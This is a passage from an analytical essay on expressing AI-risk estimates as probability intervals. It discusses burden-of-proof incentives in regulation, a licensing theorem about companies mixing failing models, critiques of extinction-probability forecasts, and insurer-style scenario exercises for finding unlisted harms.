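Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, suggest explaining an interval by comparing it with familiar events. An evaluator who puts the chance of an inaccurate answer between 25 and 50 per cent thinks it at least as likely as two heads in two coin tosses, and at most as likely as one head in one toss. The paper also suggests rating the knowledge behind the interval as strong, moderate or weak. This rating would be just as useful with a single posterior. It would also be a large improvement on current practice, at least in the field the paper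 reviewed, fairness in hiring tools, where studies reported 75 per cent of their results with no estimate of variability.

### Who gains from a wide range

Whether a developer benefits from reporting a wide interval depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator's limit for unauthorised actions is 0.05, and a developer reports an interval of 0 to 0.091 after 20 clean deployments. If the regulator can intervene only when the lower end is above 0.05, it cannot intervene, and the developer has no reason to collect more data. If the developer may launch only when the upper end is below 0.05, it cannot launch yet. Under Walley's model with s = 2, it would need 39 clean deployments in total.

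Campaigners for restrictions can also benefit from a wide range, if policymakers act on its upper end. Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers that motivate more aggressive policy action." Analysts have a reason to give wide intervals whoever employs them, because events will seldom prove them wrong. A regulator can limit these incentives by announcing the decision rule before anyone submits an interval, and by making the party that benefits from uncertainty pay for the tests that would reduce it.

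In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) use sets of probabilities to prove a theorem about regulation that readers could easily mistake for support for interval estimates. They consider a regulator who can see a company's test results but can't look inside its model. Companies pay a fee to enter the market and choose a licence whose value depends on those results. The regulator wants every company that meets the requirement to expect a profit, and every company that fails it to expect none, so that the failing ones stay away. They prove that a suitable menu of licences exists if and only if the distributions of test results that count as failing form a credal set, which they define as closed and convex. Convexity means that any random mixture of failing distributions also fails.

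An invented case shows the reason for convexity. Suppose a rule requires accuracy above 70 per cent for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95 per cent for the first group and 50 for the second, and another scores 50 and 95. Both fail. But a company that picks between them at random for each user scores 72.5 per cent for both groups and passes. This mixture's expected income from any licence is the average of the two models' incomes, so if neither model can recover the fee, the mixture can't either. The regulator must therefore either exclude a company that technically passes or admit one that fails.

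In a simulation with three forbidden distributions, a regulator who tested against each one separately licensed an equal mixture of all three, while a regulator who tested against every possible mixture did not. This matters for checklists because the set of distributions that fail at least one item is usually not convex.

The credal set in the theorem contains the kinds of test results that the regulator forbids, not an analyst's priors, and the dishonesty the theorem guards against is mixing bad models. The theorem doesn't prove that a company will report an honest interval, or that intervals are better than single posteriors. Its practical lesson for vagueness is that a regulator can put the burden of proof on the company by making it bet on its own results.

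### Estimates with no basis in either form

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection applies to both intervals and single numbers. They argue that a government must give people reasons for restricting their freedom, and that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI don't provide any. No comparable past events exist from which to calculate a frequency. There is also no trusted theory like the one that lets astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Forecasters are left with personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts spent months trying to persuade one another, and the middle half of their estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 still ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

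Reporting "0.25 to 12 per cent" would show this disagreement but would not make either end better founded. The objection is much weaker for the company's agent, because its deployments are repeated and similar, so even 20 of them are evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of comparable events a matter of degree, and they accept both forecasts of AI milestones and the use of risk estimates by private companies.

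They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development. But somebody still has to decide which estimates belong in the range. One reader commented on the essay that such policies should also be good on balance if the risk is high. An analyst with a set of priors would agree, because a policy that has to work across a range must work at both ends.

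Other critics doubt that we know which outcomes to assign probabilities to. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with drug safety, where regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver but do know what liver damage is. It argues that many possible harms from the most advanced AI have never happened and that nobody has thought of them yet. Probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the outcomes.

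Their partial remedy is to have one team write detailed accounts of imagined catastrophes while a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they were asked to price a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, with the street corner and wind speed specified. Repeating the process identifies harms that hadn't been imagined before, though Carpenter and colleagues don't claim that it can ever find them all.

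Leaving harms off the list can make the upper end of an interval for overall AI risk invalid, but not the lower end. If an analyst has sound lower probabilities for the listed harms, the largest of them is also a valid lower bound on the probability that some serious harm occurs, because adding harms to the list can't lower that probability. The sum of the upper probabilities, however, bounds only the risk from the listed harms. An analyst can't present it as an upper bound on the risk from AI without separate evidence that nothing important is missing.
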